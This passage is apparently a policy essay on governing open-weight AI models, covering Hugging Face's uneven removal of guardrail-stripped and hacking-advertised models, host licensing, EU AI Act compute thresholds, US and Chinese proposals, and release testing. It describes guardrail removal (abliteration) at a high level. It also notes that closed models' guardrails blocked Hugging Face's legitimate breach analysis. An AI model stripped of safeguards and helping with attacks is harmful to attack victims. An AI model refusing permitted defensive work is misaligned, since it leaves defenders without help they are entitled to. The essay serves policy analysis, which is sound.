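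Hugging Face's enforcement has been inconsistent. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its guardrails removed, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts advertised models for cyberattacks, and the makers of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

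The removed model and the one that stayed may differ little except in name. If so, an uploader can satisfy Hugging Face by choosing a less conspicuous name. The model advertised with ransomware is easier to judge, because its makers' description appears to break the policy.

A model stripped of its guardrails is harder to judge when it has no stated purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops guardrail-removal software, told Stokel-Walker that removal simply turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese summary of the dispute, also reports his claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody has good figures to test that claim. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that defenders can use these models to investigate flaws, but objects to offering them to everyone. He says determined criminals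 could remove the guardrails themselves, but that distributing the result on a mass scale is different. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Andy Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels torn. He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction, which would suit most legitimate users.

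The code-sharing site GitHub has dealt with a similar problem for longer. It prohibits direct support for unlawful attacks that are causing technical harm, but allows material that had a dual-use purpose before anyone abused it. A researcher can therefore publish code that demonstrates a flaw. The comparison with models is imperfect because the code becomes much less useful to attackers once people fix the flaw, while a capable model can help with flaws that nobody has found yet.

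Hugging Face could judge uploads by what the model can do as well as by how its makers describe it. A workable policy might treat four typical uploads like this:

| Upload | Main consideration | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Small model without refusals, offered for fiction | It has little dangerous ability to unlock | Leave it up |
| Leading model without refusals, no stated purpose | It could help with many crimes, and has some research uses | Limit downloads to identified accounts |
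| Leading model with extra training in exploits, offered to penetration testers | The purpose is lawful but the ability is greater | Require evidence of authorised work |
| Any model advertised for making ransomware | The advertised purpose is criminal | Remove it |

Some uploaders already restrict access slightly. Users had to accept conditions before downloading the remaining stripped version of GLM-5.3, whereas Hugging Face's record for the original shows no such requirement. But accepting conditions does not establish who someone is, and anyone who passes a stricter check could still upload the model elsewhere.

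Deleting models from a hosting site has the same weakness. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned image generators designed to imitate real people. Users saved the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when journalists sent Hugging Face a list of models for making sexual deepfakes, the company removed only some of them.

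According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a model, but the report opens a public discussion. Other users can then see and answer the complaint. The discussion may also draw attention to a dangerous model before anyone removes it, so reports of the most serious cases should be private.

Automated checks are better at detecting malware hidden in a model's files than at detecting harmful purposes. A scanner can recognise malware's code, but no similar signature distinguishes a model stripped of its guardrails for researchers from one stripped for criminals. In November a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that carried a Windows trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the victim's computer. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports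 that Hugging Face disabled all five but that a copy of one remained on another site, Ollama. One account had presented its two infected files as "uncensored" models, so people who look for models without guardrails may become victims themselves.

### Companies that run the models

A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can do more to prevent misuse than a download site can, because it sees customers' requests and can refuse them. GLM-5.3's licence requires a firm that sells access to the model to pass a Z.ai security review if the firm and its affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion in any twelve months, which gives Z.ai some influence over the largest hosts. noze notes that Z.ai decides what the review covers. Z.ai could examine how a host detects attacks, or focus on matters that have little to do with misuse.

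Amazon, Google and Microsoft are well above the threshold, but they already have large security teams. Smaller hosts need no review. One of them, Featherless, sells access to GLM-5.3 at the same price as Z.ai. The licence also exempts companies that only pass requests to a model hosted by someone else. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker who targeted South Korean banks reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. A reseller that only passed requests to GLM-5.3 on another company's servers would not need Z.ai's approval.

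A rule aimed at misuse would depend on what the host sells, regardless of its revenue. A firm that lets anonymous customers run hundreds of hacking agents deserves more scrutiny than a large cloud company that offers the model to a few hospitals. Governments could require both to identify heavy users, look for signs of attacks and keep records for investigators. Such rules would reduce privacy, and attackers could still move to their own hardware or to a host in another country. But the rules would cover the kind of access that criminals apparently used this autumn.

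### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not prohibit anyone from publishing weights. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The duties depend on both the licence and the model's potential to cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk:

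| Type of general-purpose model | What its developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open licence, no systemic risk | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| Other licence, no systemic risk | The same, plus keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model |
| Systemic risk, under any licence | All of the above, plus test the model against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

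The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly four times the threshold.

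If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the estimate counts only those. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so by this formula it would reach the threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens. A model can therefore be very good at hacking and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk anyway, but it has to notice the danger first, preferably before the developer publishes the weights.

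The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 exclude models from the open-model exemption if their licences forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain size. Kimi K3's $20 million threshold should therefore disqualify it, and GLM-5.3's condition for large hosts probably does the same. GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence, which meets this part of the test.

People who modify a model can also become responsible for it under the Act. Under the Commission's guideline, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold sensibly excludes a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters. It also excludes almost everyone who removes guardrails, because abliteration takes a tiny fraction of that amount, and the computing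 power a change takes is a very weak indication of how dangerous it is. Other laws may still punish what these people do with the model.

The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such a request would mainly affect the official download and European hosts. The Act's most useful duties for open-weight models are therefore those that developers must meet before release.

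### American and Chinese proposals

Congress has not passed a law against publishing weights. In August 2025, AI Frontiers described repeated bipartisan proposals from its members that would have allowed open release of only low-risk frontier models and made it a crime to upload or even download riskier ones. It also listed California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont among the states that had considered making developers liable when other people misuse or modify their models.

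Liability for misuse would affect open-weight developers far more than closed ones, because open-weight developers can't monitor users or cut them off. It could discourage reckless releases, but it could also stop a small company from publishing a useful model if a court might later hold it liable for someone else's fine-tuning. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 are milder. They allow open release and mainly require the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents.

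In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. A ban could keep Kimi and GLM out of American companies and clouds, which might reduce the risk of depending on software from a rival state. Criminals would probably ignore the ban while defenders obeyed it, so it would do little to prevent misuse.

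More recent American proposals concern dangerous models in general. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress became public in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. For an open-weight model, the government would have to win in court before the weights were published. With GLM-5.3, whose developer was in Beijing, it would have had eleven days from the announcement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes AI legislation more likely, but President Trump could veto it.

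On 16 October, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers' use of a model through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would remain available. It also promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

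A model is not public until its developer publishes it, so a Chinese company might need a licence to release a restricted model for the first time, even if the procedure were simple. If the final rules work that way, the Chinese government could block an open release. It could use that power to require safety tests, but it could also refuse a licence for commercial or military reasons, which would do more to preserve China's advantage than to protect people from misuse.

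### The July letter

Four days after the reports of a possible ban, 25 companies signed an open letter asking American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but companies that did soon signed too. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon and OpenAI, and Google also appears in the later version. Anthropic did not sign.

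Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) acknowledges that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders nevertheless need models comparable to those attackers use. It also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Users' loss of access to Fable 5 the month before illustrates the last risk.

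Hugging Face, one of the original signatories, ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines during the July break-in because the guardrails of leading closed models had blocked its analysis of the attack, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports. Verified access might have solved the problem if Hugging Face had arranged it in advance. During an attack, though, a company can't wait two days for an answer to its application, and it may not want to send evidence of the break-in to another firm. The incident is strong evidence for keeping a capable open-weight model ready, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models immediately, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being several months behind the frontier.

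Supporters of open weights also argue that public scrutiny makes models safer. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* makes this case and accuses closed providers of lobbying against cheaper rivals. Closed providers do have a commercial motive, but so do many of the letter's signatories, who sell chips or hosting for open models. Scrutiny does help researchers find faults. But criminals don't want a model's refusals improved, whereas users of ordinary open-source software want its flaws fixed.

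The letter's call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is its least convincing part. That standard works for a hosted model because the provider can change the model after the first serious incident. But by the time an open-weight model causes a demonstrated harm, people already have copies, so a government that always waited for such proof could use it only to restrict later models.

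OpenAI signed the letter, but on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3. Worrying about a particular model is consistent with opposing a ban. Anthropic did not sign the letter. However, Willison quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei did want action against large-scale distillation, which the letter defends as a normal technique unless someone obtains the outputs unlawfully.

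### Tests before release

Özcan and colleagues object that each developer now decides alone whether to publish, with no common standard. They want shared standards that set stricter release conditions for more capable models, and under which developers might offer some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. They also want stronger defences outside AI, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, because some models will be misused whatever standards are adopted.

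Release standards would be hard to enforce. If the EU and the United States adopted strict standards and China did not, Western developers would delay releases while attackers downloaded Chinese models. The standards would also need tests that can identify a dangerous model before its release, and such tests barely exist for biology. A threshold set too low would keep harmless models from hospitals and small companies. These problems are good reasons to start with a few severe risks and to seek agreement with China, whose leading developers have themselves begun to delay releases and filter training data.

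Many developers follow a simpler rule and release open weights only when closed models are already somewhat better. AI Frontiers described this as an emerging consensus in 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before the stronger GPT-5 and Meta considered keeping its best models closed. The delay gives defenders time and lets researchers study a new ability while a provider can still withdraw it. However, a model can lag by different amounts in different fields. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall, but CAISI found it only four months behind in hacking, which a rule based on general ability would have missed. Defenders also need longer to prepare for some dangers than others, so the same delay could be too long for programming and far too short for biology.

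AI Frontiers objects to any permanent gap. It argues that the public would come to depend on a few companies for the best technology and be unable to inspect or adapt it. It would have governments restrict a powerful open model only if the model poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce by means with fewer drawbacks. When it made this argument in August 2025, it could reasonably say that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. GLM-5.3 and the ARTEX break-ins have made that claim much harder to defend for hacking. The concern about dependence has also become stronger, because the US government has shown that it can make a leading closed model unavailable in an evening.

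Even so, AI Frontiers accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with public institutes and document their decision. Özcan and colleagues want much of the same information, but would also set conditions that developers must meet. Either proposal would have required Z.ai to show someone outside the company what it learned in those eleven days, but only Özcan and colleagues' proposal could have stopped the release against Z.ai's wishes if the results were bad.
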